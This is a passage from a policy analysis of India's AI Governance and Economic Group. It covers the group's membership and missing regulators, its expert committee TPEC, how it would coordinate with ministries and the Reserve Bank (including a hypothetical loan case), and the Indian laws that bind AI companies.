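Two of the ten members are politicians and eight are officials or advisers. Four of the eight are Secretaries, who run departments. The chief executive of NITI Aayog, the NSCS representative and the two Advisers mainly provide advice. The group has plenty of expertise, but its members can directly carry out decisions in only a limited part of government.

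Grouping the seats by institution shows how much weight MeitY has.

| Institution | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY | 3 | Minister, Minister of State, Secretary |
| Finance ministry | 2 | Chief Economic Adviser, Secretary of Economic Affairs |
| Offices that advise the Prime Minister | 3 | Principal Scientific Adviser, CEO of NITI Aayog, NSCS representative |
| Other departments | 2 | Secretaries of Telecommunications and of Science and Technology |

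MeitY holds three of the ten seats, but its members' roles matter more than their number because the group has no voting rule. MeitY's minister leads the discussion and its Secretary calls the meetings. Both of the group's ministers are from MeitY, so they are the only members with political authority of their own. A Secretary from another department who objected to a MeitY proposal would be disagreeing with a Cabinet minister without their own minister present.

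Members from outside MeitY still have ways to resist. A Secretary can refuse to agree until his or her minister has considered the matter, which would delay any decision affecting that department. The three members from offices around the Prime Minister could also raise a dispute there. These safeguards work best when a proposal needs another department's consent, and do little when MeitY has not put a subject on the agenda.

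The duties on employment are the most exposed to that problem. The labour ministry has no seat, and the government did not mention labour when it announced that members came from "policy development, science and technology, security and economic affairs". Nageswaran and Jain are best placed to argue for slowing a use of AI that threatens jobs, but both lead advisory offices. Thakur could help find money for the workers affected. None of the three runs the employment services or training schemes that a transition plan would need.

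## Who is outside the group, and does its expert committee make up for it?

The Guidelines suggested a wider membership for the AI Governance Group (AIGG) than MeitY gave the AIGEG. The suggested members included regulators and the ministries of home and external affairs, all of which MeitY left out. MeitY also gave no seat to the ministries of labour, law, health or education, to state governments, or to anyone outside government. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) partly makes up for this by including two professors and three industry associations, but it has no seat for regulators, trade unions or civil society.

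### The membership the Guidelines proposed

MeitY's drafting committee named fourteen bodies for the AIGG and called its list "illustrative and subject to periodic reviews". Under the Guidelines, the Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the AIGG.

| Body | Role proposed in the AIGG | Role in the AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Chair | Member |
| MeitY | Member | Chair, vice-chair and convener |
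| Department of Telecommunications | Member | Member |
| Department of Science and Technology | Member | Member |
| NITI Aayog | Member | Member |
| Ministry of Home Affairs | Member | None |
| Ministry of External Affairs | Member | None |
| TRAI, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board | Members | None |
| Reserve Bank, SEBI, Indian Council of Medical Research, University Grants Commission | Members, as examples of sectoral bodies | None |
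| Chief Economic Adviser | None | Member |
| Department of Economic Affairs | None | Member |
| National Security Council Secretariat | None | Member |

MeitY kept five of the fourteen bodies and dropped the other nine, including every regulator. The Chief Economic Adviser and the Department of Economic Affairs probably joined because the AIGEG took on the Economic Survey's proposals about jobs. The National Security Council Secretariat covers some of the issues that the home ministry would have covered.

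MeitY gave no reason for these changes in its memorandum. It may have wanted to limit the group's size, since the drafting committee wanted a "small and effective" body and fourteen institutions would hardly be small. But MeitY took three of the ten seats itself, and could have given at least one or two of them to regulators.

### The missing regulators

The clearest published criticism came from Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the software company Persistent Systems, in an opinion column for IAPP. Nadkarni called the exclusion of regulators a "notable gap" and named TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank and SEBI. Nadkarni wrote that the gap had prompted public discussion and questions about how comprehensive the new arrangement was, but named no other critics, so the column is weak evidence of a wider dispute. The exclusion itself is well supported,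 because all five bodies were on the Guidelines' list and none is in the memorandum.

The closest thing to an official reply is in IndiaAI's general article on the group. IndiaAI says there that the AIGEG will keep policy, implementation and oversight aligned across sectors while letting regulators "retain their domain-specific roles".

That addresses the fear that the group might take over the regulators' work, which it could not legally do anyway, but not Nadkarni's point about who takes part in the discussion. The drafting committee had wanted regulators to take the lead in monitoring harms, giving guidance and enforcing the law in their own fields, and also to sit on the AIGG. MeitY kept the regulators' lead role but dropped their seats on the group.

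The reply is weakest for the Competition Commission, which polices mergers and anti-competitive conduct, and the Data Protection Board, which rules on breaches of India's data protection law. Neither has a single "domain" in IndiaAI's sense, because the laws they enforce apply to banks, hospitals and online shops. The Guidelines raise several questions that would concern them, including whether developers may train models on personal data that people have made public, and whether limiting data to the purpose for which a company collected it is compatible with how modern AI works. The Guidelines also list market concentration among the causes of systemic risk. These are cross-sectoral issues, which the group must oversee under duty 1.

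The Reserve Bank's absence has a different cost. The group lacks the regulator whose work on AI most influenced India's own policy.

There is a reasonable case for keeping regulators at some distance from the group. They investigate companies and rule on complaints, and they might look less independent if they regularly sat under a minister whose ministry promotes AI. A regulator that had helped write the group's guidelines might also find it awkward to depart from them in a later case. This argument is strongest for the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board, which act much like courts.

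But it is an argument against full membership, and MeitY could have made regulators invitees instead. Its 2025 drafting committee included an "invitee member". The AIGEG's memorandum has no such category, although it does not bar the convener from inviting a regulator to a meeting.

Some regulators can also reach the group through a parent ministry. The telecoms department can pass on TRAI's views, the finance ministry those of the Reserve Bank and SEBI, and MeitY those of the Data Protection Board. The Competition Commission, the medical research council and the University Grants Commission lack even this link, because the ministries of corporate affairs, health and education are outside the group.

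### Other absences

The retired civil servant who wrote in ThePrint also objected to the absence of defence, education, industry and academia. The civil servant acknowledged that the government might have left out defence for reasons of operational security. But the education ministry should have a permanent seat, the civil servant argued, because children starting school now will enter a very different labour market around 2040.

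Other gaps become visible when one compares the memorandum's list of members with its list of duties.

| Absent from the AIGEG | Duties most affected | On the Guidelines' list? | How the gap came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 1, 2 | Yes | Raised in IAPP |
| Home affairs ministry | 5 | Yes | Memorandum |
| External affairs ministry | 6 | Yes | Memorandum |
| Labour ministry | 7, 8, 9 | No | Memorandum |
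| Law ministry | 2, 5 | No | Memorandum |
| Health ministry | 4, 8 | Only through the medical research council | Memorandum |
| Education ministry | 9 | Only through the University Grants Commission | Raised in ThePrint |
| Defence ministry | 5, 6 | No | Raised in ThePrint |
| State governments | 9 | No | Memorandum |
| Trade unions | 7, 9 | No | Memorandum |
| Civil society | 5, 7 | No | Memorandum |

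The labour ministry is the most serious omission. The drafting committee had little reason to include it, since the AIGG it proposed had no duties on employment. MeitY then added three employment duties and two seats for the finance ministry, but no seats for the ministries responsible for labour and vocational skills.

The external affairs ministry's absence is harder to explain, because the drafting committee included it. Under Duty 6, the group is to develop India's position on AI governance, and Indian diplomats will have to defend that position abroad. The Guidelines also list AI diplomacy among the responsibilities of government agencies such as the ministry.

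The law ministry's absence from the group matters less, because the government must consult it before sending a bill to the Cabinet. The main risk is that the group could waste months on an amendment that the government's lawyers then find unworkable.

Health and education may matter more than they seemed to in April. Two weeks after the memorandum, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group was expected to steer most AI funding towards a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education. Officials wanted measurable results within 12 to 18 months. They spoke anonymously, so this may have been an early idea rather than a settled plan. If the group followed it, its priorities would lie in three fields whose ministries have no seat.

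Those ministries could still object to a decision that affected them, because the Cabinet's rules require their agreement, but others would already have shaped the plan. The states would be in an even weaker position. India's Constitution gives them the main responsibility for public health and agriculture, but the rules on agreement between central departments do not protect them.

### Ways in for people outside government

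S. Krishnan, MeitY's Secretary, wrote in his foreword to the MeitY Guidelines that the framework would develop through "consistent dialogue" with experts, industry and civil society. The AIGEG's only provision for such dialogue is duty 7, under which it is to work with "industry and other stakeholders" on its roadmap. Trade unions and civil society organisations could qualify as stakeholders, but the group decides whether to consult them.

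Outsiders might be heard in two other ways. Aryan reported that officials planned consultations to identify the kinds of jobs AI would affect. Unions would be an obvious source, since their members see changes in daily work before they show up in national statistics. The second way is through the consultation paper on AI rules that Ashwini Vaishnaw promised in October. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), it would concentrate on AI safety and deepfakes. Anyone could respond to the paper once it appears, but they would have a say only on proposed rules, not on the group's other work.

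Civil society groups have complained about an earlier MeitY consultation on changes to India's internet rules. The Federal's *IT rules amendment* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights organisation, said private-sector representatives attended the same session as the IFF, even though industry had already had its own meeting. The IFF also accused the government of a continuing failure to follow its 2014 policy on consulting the public before it legislates. The dispute did not involve the AIGEG, but it suggests that a promise to consult "stakeholders" means little until MeitY says whom it will hear and how.

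### The expert committee

The drafting committee had proposed TPEC alongside the AIGG, as a small group of specialists to advise it. MeitY created both bodies on 13 April. Its *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) is an office memorandum with the same file number, signatory and ministerial approval as the AIGEG's. The government announced TPEC on 18 April, two days after the AIGEG.

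TPEC has six members, including its chair.

| Member | What the member brings |
|---|---|
| Secretary, MeitY (chair) | Runs the ministry's administration and convenes the AIGEG |
| Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | AI researcher who chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines |
| Rajat Moona, Director of IIT Gandhinagar | Computer scientist and head of a public engineering institute |
| Representative of Nasscom | Software and IT services companies |
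| Representative of the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) | Data protection and cybersecurity |
| Representative of the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT) | Makers of electronics and computer hardware |

MeitY appointed the two professors by name, whereas every seat on the AIGEG belongs to an office or institution. It did not name the three industry representatives, so their associations can presumably choose and replace them.

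The memorandum gives the committee six tasks:

1. Provide expertise to the "AI Governance Group" and help it work effectively.
2. Brief the group on nationally important matters of AI policy and governance.
3. Advise on new and emerging capabilities of AI.
4. Identify potential risks and gaps in regulation.
5. Track developments in AI policy around the world.
6. Advise on India's diplomacy on AI governance.

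The first task still refers to the AIGG, the body that the Guidelines had proposed. MeitY took all six tasks from the Guidelines and evidently did not revise them after it merged the AIGG with the Economic Survey's council. As a result, the AIGEG has three duties on jobs and the pace of AI adoption, but its expert committee has no task on either.

TPEC's role is purely advisory. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) cites the ministry's statement that the AIGEG sets strategy and coordinates policy, while TPEC turns technical and policy issues into "actionable insights". IANS's *MeitY forms tech policy panel to guide AI governance group* (2026) adds that the committee should consider India's social, economic and strategic priorities. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026)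 explains that final decisions stay with the AIGEG and the ministries.

*Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, a page from the government's e-governance division (NeGD), calls the committee a "standing" body. The committee's memorandum is consistent with that, since it sets no end date. It also sets no timetable for meetings and does not require the committee to publish its advice. Neither memorandum requires the AIGEG to ask for that advice or to give reasons for rejecting it.

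### What TPEC adds

The committee's main contribution is technical knowledge. Two of the AIGEG's members, Ajay Kumar Sood and Umesh Waghmare, are eminent physicists, and most of the others are politicians, career officials or economists. Ravindran works on AI itself. He also knows why the Guidelines were written as they were, which should help when officials disagree about what a passage means.

Ravindran's committee, which drafted the Guidelines, concluded in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law, given the risks at the time. TPEC must now identify gaps in regulation, and Vaishnaw has since said that a law is necessary. Ravindran may be the best person to explain what has changed, but he would be reviewing his own committee's conclusion. Moona is the only other academic who could challenge it.

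TPEC's task of following new capabilities has become more urgent. MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay to its consultation paper, amid what Hindustan Times called "global concerns over AI and encryption". Two professors can explain such developments to ministers, but they would need help from a body with staff and computers to test the models. The Guidelines gave testing to the AI Safety Institute, which was also to supply TPEC and the AIGG with risk assessments and reports on companies' compliance. Neither of the April memorandums mentions the institute, so MeitY will have to arrange the institute's help separately.

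The second contribution is industry's view. Companies can warn the group that a rule is technically impossible or would cost small firms too much, and DSCI's security knowledge is relevant to several of the risks in the Guidelines. TPEC also partly answers ThePrint's complaint that industry and academia would be heard only through "sporadic consultation", because it gives them a permanent channel to the group, though still no seat on it.

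That channel gives industry a great deal of weight. Industry associations hold three of the six seats, and two of the three are closely related, because Nasscom founded DSCI. The Guidelines had described a different mix. They suggested experts in five fields:

- research on frontier technologies
- engineering and data science
- law and public policy
- public administration
- national security, including law enforcement

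Industry associations were not on that list. The two professors cover the technical fields and Krishnan covers public administration, but MeitY reserved no seat for a lawyer or a security specialist. An association could nominate someone with that background, but the nominee would represent the association's members. The lack of law-enforcement experience matters because, under the Guidelines, police and other agencies were expected to work with TPEC on using reports of AI incidents to protect telecoms networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

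In 2025, the Centre for Internet & Society proposed two safeguards against industry influence, a cap on posts and disclosure of affiliations. MeitY adopted neither for TPEC. Industry influence is most concerning in the fourth task, because the associations will help decide where the rules on their own members fall short. TPEC cannot make rules, which limits the danger, but its advice could determine which gaps the AIGEG studies first.

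The committee adds little on employment. Nasscom represents the IT services companies whose future worried the Economic Survey's economists, and it could tell the group early if those companies were hiring fewer graduates. But the same companies may save money by replacing staff with AI, and nobody on TPEC represents the staff. The committee has no seat for a labour economist either. The AIGEG will have to rely on the Chief Economic Adviser and any outside advice it seeks for duties 7 to 9. The AI Safety Institute could also help, since the Guidelines include forecasting AI's effects on labour among its tasks.

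### One official in both bodies

Krishnan chairs TPEC and convenes the AIGEG, so he knows which questions the group is about to discuss and can ask the experts for advice in time. He can also put an urgent warning from them on the group's agenda.

It also means that technical advice reaches the group through MeitY. The drafting committee had wanted MeitY to set up TPEC, without saying who should chair it, and had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair the body TPEC would advise. Under the April memorandums, Krishnan, MeitY's Secretary, chairs TPEC and convenes the group, which his own minister chairs. If the professors thought a MeitY policy was mistaken, the other members of the AIGEG might learn of their objection only from Krishnan.

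There is no sign that Krishnan has held back any advice, and the problem would be the same with any other Secretary. Sood gives the group a partly independent source of advice, because he has his own office and has published his own papers on AI governance. MeitY could also reduce the risk without changing either memorandum, because briefing the group is already TPEC's second task and Krishnan could let Ravindran and Moona do it in person.

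## How is it meant to coordinate ministries and regulators?

Four of the group's nine duties (numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6) involve aligning other public bodies on AI. The members can agree on what should happen, but a ministry or regulator then has to carry it out under its own powers. This is likely to work when two bodies have written conflicting rules without realizing it, but much less likely when one of them would have to give something up.

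### Duty 1: policy and cross-sector questions

In practice, coordinating policy means finding out what each body plans to do about AI, spotting conflicts and getting the bodies to agree on how to resolve them. The group must also oversee "cross-sectoral" issues, a term that MeitY did not define in its memorandum.

Coordination makes sense when one authority cannot settle a question without affecting what another requires. Health authorities are mainly responsible for judging whether scan-reading software is accurate enough for a hospital. But deciding whether the hospital may send scans abroad so that the developer can improve the software also involves data protection, and possibly national security. Coordination also makes sense when sectors share suppliers. If banks, hospitals and schools all buy services built on the same few AI models, three sets of officials may examine the same company,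 or each may assume that another has done so.

The most concrete thing the group could produce is a "master circular", the Indian term for a single document that gathers the current instructions on a subject. MeitY's Guidelines propose one that would list good practice and the regulations that apply to AI. They also propose common standards for content authentication, data integrity, cybersecurity and fairness. MeitY could publish the circular and the AI Safety Institute could draft the standards, but each regulator would have to check the part on its own field and keep it current.

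The group could also check regulators' plans against the Guidelines' principles for regulators. Under these, regulators should prioritise real and present harm, choose the least burdensome instrument that works, and require licences or approvals only when necessary.

### Duty 3: national initiatives

Duty 3 is to oversee AI governance initiatives in both the public and private sectors. Vaishnaw can already give instructions on the public IndiaAI programme, because MeitY runs it. In the private sector, the group can ask Nasscom how many firms use its Responsible AI Resource Kit, a set of tools and guidance for businesses. It can also encourage other firms to adopt the kit, but cannot require them to.

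Incident reporting is a good candidate for oversight because at least two public bodies have plans for it. The Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI report includes a sample form for reporting AI incidents. MeitY's Guidelines propose a national, federated system, in which separate bodies would collect reports and share them. If the two define an incident differently, nobody will be able to combine the results, and a bank may have to report one failure twice. The group could agree on a common set of questions. MeitY would then run the national database, and regulators would collect reports from their own sectors.

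### Duty 4: useful deployment

The memorandum does not specify which sectors are "key" or how to judge whether a use of AI is beneficial. The group could settle both by publishing a list of priorities and then directing MeitY's resources to those priorities. Those resources include the IndiaAI programme, which by February 2026 had more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and was aiming for 100,000. Its AIKosh platform held more than 9,500 datasets.

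Promoting AI takes more than one ministry, as the example of finance shows. The Reserve Bank surveyed 612 banks and other financial firms in early 2025 and found that only 127, about 21%, used AI or were developing it. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks did. Firms blamed a lack of skilled staff, high costs, poor data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty. The FREE-AI committee wanted small lenders to rent computing power through shared facilities, which could start with IndiaAI's chips. That would involve both MeitY, which has the chips, and the Reserve Bank, which knows which lenders are ready to use such a service.

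### Duty 6: India's position

Under duty 6, the group could write a national strategy on AI governance or a common brief for officials who negotiate abroad. The brief would be useful because several Indian bodies deal with AI internationally. The Reserve Bank discusses AI's risks to banks with other central banks, the commerce ministry negotiates trade rules on data, and diplomats handle wider agreements.

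The position also needs updating. In August 2025 the FREE-AI committee said India's existing laws were sufficient for current AI risks. MeitY's drafting committee shared that view before Vaishnaw called for a law. Indian officials need one agreed answer when they have to explain abroad whether the country favours new AI legislation, and under duty 6 the group should supply it.

### How the Reserve Bank built its own framework

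In December 2024, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) announced a committee to write a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI, or FREE-AI. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired it. The other members included Balaraman Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh, an Additional Secretary from MeitY, a lawyer, and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India.

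Ravindran and Ghosh also helped draft MeitY's Guidelines, which adopted the Reserve Bank committee's seven principles. The Reserve Bank and MeitY thus coordinated through shared members, without a standing body.

The survey gave the committee reason to worry about the firms that already used AI. Of the 127, only 35% checked their models for bias and fairness, and only while developing them. Just 18% kept audit logs. In a second, more detailed survey of 76 firms, 85% of respondents wanted a regulatory framework.

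The committee made 26 recommendations in August 2025. Some would help firms adopt AI by providing shared financial data, a test environment for new models and a fund of 50 billion rupees. Others would control the risks. Each firm's board would approve an AI policy, firms would tell customers when they were dealing with AI, and auditors would examine AI systems. The committee also wanted regulators to be more lenient about compliance when a use of AI carried little risk.

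The Reserve Bank committee and MeitY share principles, but their policies differ on accountability. The committee's principle holds the firm that deploys an AI system fully accountable for the system's decisions. MeitY's divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their function, the risk of harm and the care expected of them. A bank that buys a faulty model could be fully accountable under the first and share responsibility with its supplier under the second. The two principles can coexist, since the Reserve Bank regulates banks and not most software companies, but someone has to explain to banks and their suppliers how the principles fit together.

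By late 2026 the Reserve Bank had turned part of the FREE-AI report into guidance. It had drafted principles for credit models in August 2024. In June 2026 it invited comments on a broader draft covering all the models that lenders use, citing both the earlier draft and the FREE-AI report (RBI, 2026). It issued the final version on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

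Lenders remain accountable for the results of models they buy, and should validate those models independently even if the supplier has certified them. A board committee should approve high-risk models, and staff should be able to override an AI system or switch it off. The Reserve Bank said further AI requirements may follow but gave no timetable.

The guidance deals mainly with the risk side of FREE-AI and does not create the shared data, the test environment or the fund. The Reserve Bank also published a related draft in July. It would require lenders to set up a board-level data governance committee and control how they share data with other companies, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). The draft takes the Reserve Bank further into a field where MeitY is responsible for the main law.

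### A hypothetical loan decision

Suppose a bank offers small business loans through a phone app. It buys an AI model that scores applicants using utility payments, tax filings and mobile phone use, hoping to reach shopkeepers who have never borrowed before. That hope is realistic, because in August 2026 the Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said AI could approve loans that people would have refused, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. But the model rejects one shopkeeper, and the bank cannot give her a clear reason.

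This one decision raises questions for at least four authorities.

| Question | Authority | Ministry responsible for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model sound, and can the bank explain its results? | Reserve Bank | Finance |
| May the bank use her phone records to score her? | Data Protection Board | MeitY |
| Did the bank mislead her or treat her unfairly? | Central Consumer Protection Authority, alongside the Reserve Bank's own consumer rules | Consumer affairs |
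| Do too many lenders depend on the same supplier? | Competition Commission | Corporate affairs |

Without coordination, the bank would meet the clashes one at a time, starting when it tested the model for bias. Under the RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), lenders should check whether a model treats some groups of customers unfairly. To check whether the model rejects women more often than similar men, the bank needs to know which applicants are women. Testing for bias by caste or religion would require more sensitive information. Yet the RBI's digital lending rules restrict lending apps to necessary data, and data protection principles support similar limits. The bank could reasonably wonder whether "necessary" includes data it needs only for the test.

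Under the draft, a lender should keep a retired model's documentation for at least ten years. But India's data protection Act requires companies to erase personal data once it has served its purpose, unless another law requires them to keep it. If the model's files contained applicants' details, the lender's lawyers would have to decide whether Reserve Bank guidance counts as such a law.

The shopkeeper's complaint would then raise the question of how much the bank must explain. The draft sets a higher standard of explanation for models that significantly affect customers, and lenders should obtain enough technical documentation from a supplier to validate its model. A large bank can insist on this in a contract, but a small co-operative bank may have to accept what the supplier offers or do without the model. The Reserve Bank would be concerned that the lender depends too heavily on one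 company, while the Competition Commission might be concerned that the supplier has too much market power, so the two could recommend different remedies.

The bank's lawyers could solve all of these problems, but other lenders would be paying lawyers to answer the same questions and would probably get different answers. Cautious banks might drop the model, leaving first-time borrowers without loans, while less cautious ones might skip the bias test.

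The AIGEG could help in five steps:

1. The Reserve Bank or an industry association tells MeitY's Secretary about the clash, and he puts it on the agenda.
2. TPEC advises on what is technically possible, such as testing for bias on a separate set of data that the bank then deletes.
3. The group invites the four authorities, since regulators have no seats of their own, and asks each to state what its law requires.
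4. They agree on a common answer. Banks might collect sensitive data only for bias tests, keep it apart from lending decisions, and remove personal details from the records they hold for ten years.
5. Each authority puts its part of the answer into its own rules or guidance, and MeitY publishes the whole in a master circular.

The group could not rule on the shopkeeper's complaint, but it could save the next bank from having to guess.

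Financial regulators can already settle such matters in a sub-committee of the Financial Stability and Development Council, which the RBI's *Annual Report* describes as a forum for coordination between regulators. That forum suits a disagreement between the RBI and SEBI, but the AIGEG would be more useful for the bias test and the ten-year records, because those problems involve data protection as well as finance.

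### What the group can require of others

All of this assumes that the authorities want to agree. If they do not, the group's power depends on whether it is dealing with a ministry or a regulator.

Under the Allocation of Business Rules, MeitY cannot add to its own list of subjects by memorandum or take a subject from another department. An AIGEG conclusion also cannot replace the agreement between departments that the Transaction of Business Rules require, or the Cabinet decision they require if the departments cannot agree.

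MeitY's memorandum gives officials from other ministries a strong reason to attend the group's meetings, but it does not bind those ministries to the group's conclusions. If the group wanted hospitals to report AI failures, for example, the health ministry, which has no seat, would consider the proposal internally, and its minister could refuse. Vaishnaw could then take the dispute to the Cabinet, whose decision would bind the health ministry. Even a department with a seat could reopen the matter after a meeting, because its Secretary may have agreed to something its minister does not want.

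The group has even less formal power over statutory regulators. The Reserve Bank is not a government department, so the rule about agreement between departments does not apply to it. It did not need MeitY's consent to issue guidance on AI, and the AIGEG could not have blocked that guidance. The June draft mentions neither the group nor MeitY's Guidelines. The two bodies may still have consulted each other, but no rule required them to.

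Unlike the AIGEG, the Reserve Bank can also issue legally binding instructions. In its 2024 draft, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, it relied on named sections of three Acts and told lenders what they "shall" do. The June 2026 draft mostly describes what lenders "should" do, but the Reserve Bank could return to binding instructions if lenders ignored the guidance.

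The central government does have some legal ways to direct regulators, but they belong to particular ministries.

| Body | How a conclusion of the group could become binding | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Another ministry | The ministry agrees and issues its own order, or the Cabinet decides | That ministry's minister, or the Cabinet |
| Reserve Bank | It issues directions under its own Acts, or the government directs it in the public interest after consulting the governor | Reserve Bank, or the finance ministry |
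| Competition Commission | It acts under the Competition Act, or the government gives it a written direction on policy | The Commission, or the corporate affairs ministry |
| Data Protection Board | The government changes the rules under the data protection Act | MeitY |

Of these regulators, MeitY has the most influence over the Board (last row), because it writes the rules the Board applies. It still could not use the group to tell the Board how to decide a particular complaint. A public direction to the Reserve Bank could damage confidence in the bank's independence, and a finance minister is unlikely to risk that over the wording of AI guidance.

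Vaishnaw has influence as chair beyond these powers. He sits in the Cabinet, and officials from other ministries know he can raise disputes there, so many would rather settle them first. He also controls resources that other bodies want. The FREE-AI committee looked to MeitY and the IndiaAI programme for chips, datasets and models, which gives the Reserve Bank a reason to cooperate apart from the memorandum.

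This influence is uneven. The finance minister is Vaishnaw's equal in the Cabinet and can decline to cooperate. It also depends on Vaishnaw's standing with his colleagues, so a less senior successor as chair would have less influence. The Reserve Bank needs the group's help with policy least, because it has its own experts and legal powers. It finished its model guidance while MeitY's promised consultation paper on AI rules was still overdue. The group is likely to have more effect on regulators that have not yet worked out an approach to AI and would welcome guidance.

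## How is it meant to hold companies to existing law?

Duty 2 requires the group to "review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines" so that companies are accountable for complying with "local laws". The group is meant to see that other bodies enforce the law. MeitY gave it no power to demand a company's records, investigate a complaint or impose a fine. If an AI company harms someone and nobody holds it responsible, the cause may be weak enforcement, which guidelines could improve. It may also be a missing law, which guidelines could not fix. Duty 5 has the group study such legal gaps, along with risks.

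### What the group would review

The memorandum does not define "existing mechanisms" or "local laws". Both phrases come from the Guidelines, where MeitY's drafting committee argued that existing law could handle many of AI's risks only if enforcement was "predictable and timely". "Local laws" presumably means Indian law, and the wording suits a market where many large AI companies are foreign. A useful review would find out how many complaints about AI each authority receives, how long it takes to act, and which complaints no authority handles because each thinks another is responsible.

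The committee also counted softer forms of pressure as accountability mechanisms. Firms could publish the results of safety tests, certify their own compliance through auditors, or answer questions from regulators and parliamentary committees. Competitors and civil society could report violations. The committee wanted voluntary compliance first and binding enforcement later, and suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule within 9 to 12 months, which would have been by November 2026. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on disclosure, so critics have little to check if a company publishes nothing.

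Guidelines under duty 2 could also settle how lenient regulators should be. The Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee wanted tolerance for first-time or one-off errors by AI systems in finance. MeitY's AI governance guidelines let each regulator choose its own approach but stress that the rule of law is "paramount". In *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), the law firm AZB & Partners read this as a departure from the Reserve Bank committee's position. Without a common approach, a bank might get a warning and a hospital a penalty for the same mistake. The group could recommend shared criteria, such as whether the firm had tested the system and reported the error itself.

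### The laws that apply to AI companies

Most of the laws in question do not mention AI. They apply to AI companies because they apply to everyone, or to everyone in a certain business. The main ones, drawn largely from the annexes to the Guidelines, are:

| Law | What it requires of an AI company | Who enforces it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), and its 2021 rules for intermediaries | No impersonation fraud; online intermediaries must act on unlawful content and label synthetic media | MeitY, the home ministry, police and courts | In force; synthetic-media rules since 20 February 2026 |
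| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Have consent or another legal basis for using personal data, use it only for the stated purpose, and collect no more than necessary | Data Protection Board | Main duties due in May 2027 under the original timetable |
| Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | No misleading claims about what an AI product does; no deficient service | Central Consumer Protection Authority, consumer commissions | In force |
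| Copyright Act, 1957 | Permission to use protected works, unless an exception applies | Courts, mostly when the owner sues | In force; its application to AI training is disputed |
| Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 (the criminal code) | No forgery, cheating by impersonation, defamation or distribution of obscene material | Police and criminal courts | In force |
| Sector rules | Varies by field | The regulator for the field | A mixture of binding rules, guidance and voluntary standards |

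The data protection Act will matter most to companies that train models on information about people. The home ministry told Parliament that penalties under it run up to 2.5 billion rupees. But the government published the Act's rules only in November 2025 and gave companies eighteen months to prepare for most of them. Until those rules apply, companies remain subject to the IT Act's older and narrower data provisions.

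Consumer law covers some harms that do not look like consumer problems. For example, if a company exaggerates the accuracy of a medical AI device, the Central Consumer Protection Authority can order corrective advertising or impose a penalty without having to judge how the model works.

How copyright law applies to AI training is less settled. Indian law allows "fair dealing" with protected works for purposes such as private research, but the drafting committee thought this exception might not cover many kinds of AI training, because it excludes commercial use and research by institutions. By November 2025, copyright owners had already sued AI developers.

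The sector rules differ in how binding they are as well as in content. Telecoms has a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. In health, the Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines call for bias audits and independent ethics review. By contrast, SEBI requires stock exchanges and other market firms to submit cybersecurity compliance reports, and those requirements extend to AI systems used in trading. Since 2022, the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required organisations in all sectors to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days.

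### The rules on synthetic media

The IT Act's most important provision for online companies is section 79, known as "safe harbour". It protects an intermediary, a company that stores or transmits information for other people, from liability for what its users post. To keep the protection, the company must not start the transmission, choose its recipients or modify its content. It must also follow the "due diligence" duties in MeitY's rules.

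On 10 February 2026 MeitY added synthetic media to those duties. The law firm Freshfields quotes the new definition, which covers audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that they seem real and depict a person or event convincingly. The definition leaves out text, so the labelling rule applies to a fabricated news broadcast but not to a fabricated news article. MeitY also excluded routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational work.

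Intermediaries that offer tools for making such media must label the results clearly and remove them if they are misused, according to DSCI, the industry body with a seat on TPEC. They must also embed metadata, hidden information that helps investigators trace a file to its source. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that MeitY cut platforms' deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three.

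*The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes two ways officials can have content removed. Section 69A of the IT Act lets the government order a platform to block content on specified grounds. Under section 79, officials notify a platform of unlawful content, and the platform risks losing its safe harbour if it does nothing. The home ministry's cybercrime centre set up an online portal, Sahyog, for these notices. The group would therefore have to review a system that partly belongs to a ministry with no seat on the group.

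### When a guideline binds a company

Government guidelines and office memorandums bind a company only when an Act, or a rule made under one, makes them binding. The synthetic-media rules are binding because MeitY made them under section 87 of the IT Act, as the legal publisher Chambers and Partners explains. The government must also lay such rules before Parliament for thirty days, according to SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation.

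The India AI Governance Guidelines have no such backing, and their guidance for companies is only advice. Guidelines from the AIGEG would start with the same status, but they could still affect companies indirectly. A regulator could copy them into its own binding directions, or a government department could write them into its contracts. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care might also consider them, though it would not have to follow them.

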